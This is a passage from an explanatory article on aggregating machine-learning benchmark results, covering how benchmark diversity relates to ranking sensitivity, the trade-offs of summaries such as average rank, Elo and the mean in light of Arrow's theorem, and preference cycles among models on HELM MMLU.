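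For benchmarks that average ranks or wins, they kept the top 20% of models and searched for the set of other models whose inclusion would change the order most. For benchmarks that average scores, they simulated replacing some of each task's labels with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that task but keeps their order, so it has the same effect as giving the task less weight.

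The more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that changed order was 0.96 across the seven benchmarks based on scores and 0.61 across the 11 based on ranks. With sensitivity measured by the largest move of any one model, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.50. The plots also include artificial benchmarks with identical or random tasks. If the calculations included them too, those extreme points would have raised the correlations.

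OpenLLM, a collection of six language-model tasks, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst case reversed the order of 54% of its model pairs. SuperGLUE, whose tasks are more alike, had a diversity of 0.13, and its worst case reversed 12%. These worst cases can remove almost all of a task's influence, which is too severe a change to call irrelevant. When Zhang and Hardt left at least half of each task's labels intact, the share of reversed pairs for OpenLLM fell to 13%, but one model still moved by 45% of the length of the ranking.

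By the same measure, the five-method OOD example has a diversity of 0.90. Five methods ranked at random in eight columns would average about 0.88, so the order is no more consistent across columns than expected by chance. Different summaries can therefore easily give different winners. Including some very weak detectors would lower the diversity, since they would rank last in most columns, but it wouldn't make the order of the five any clearer.

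### What each way out costs

Each way around Arrow's theorem gives something up. The table compares the summaries on three properties that a reader might want:

| Summary | Uses the size of differences | A pair's order can't change when a third method joins | Always gives an overall order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank, win rate | no | no | yes |
| Elo | no | no | yes |
| Rescaled AUC, Champion Delta | yes | no | yes |
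| Mean, interquartile mean | yes | yes | yes |
| Skill score with a fixed reference | yes | yes | yes |
| Pairwise results in the Multiple Comparison Matrix | yes | yes | no |

The mean, the interquartile mean and the skill score have all three properties, because Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use ranks alone. But they assume that score differences are comparable across datasets. Zhang and Hardt add that even when two tasks use the same scale, improvement may be easier on one of them, so an average rewards work on the easier task.

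Reporting results for each pair avoids that assumption if the report uses only wins and losses, but circles may prevent an overall order. Gordienko and colleagues looked for circles in HELM MMLU, the language-model test described earlier, counting one model as beating another if it did better on most measures, such as accuracy and speed. They found at least one circle in 51 of the 57 subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two.

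They also describe conditions that rule out such circles. One is that the models fit on a line so that each voter has a favourite point and ranks models lower the farther they are from it in either direction. Majority results then give a consistent order that doesn't depend on which other models are present. This condition held across all 57 subjects in 1,426 (41%) of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested. It fails for RMDS, VIM and TempScale because the middle method of three on such a line can never be a voter's last choice, and each of these detectors is the worst of the three in at least one column.

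A researcher can also leave some pairs of methods unranked. The strictest rule places one method above another only if it does at least as well on every dataset. Among the ten pairs in the OOD example, only TempScale and MSP can be ranked this way. A rule that allows a few losses would rank more pairs, but it could bring back circles. For instance, allowing up to three losses in eight columns brings back the circle among RMDS, VIM and TempScale.
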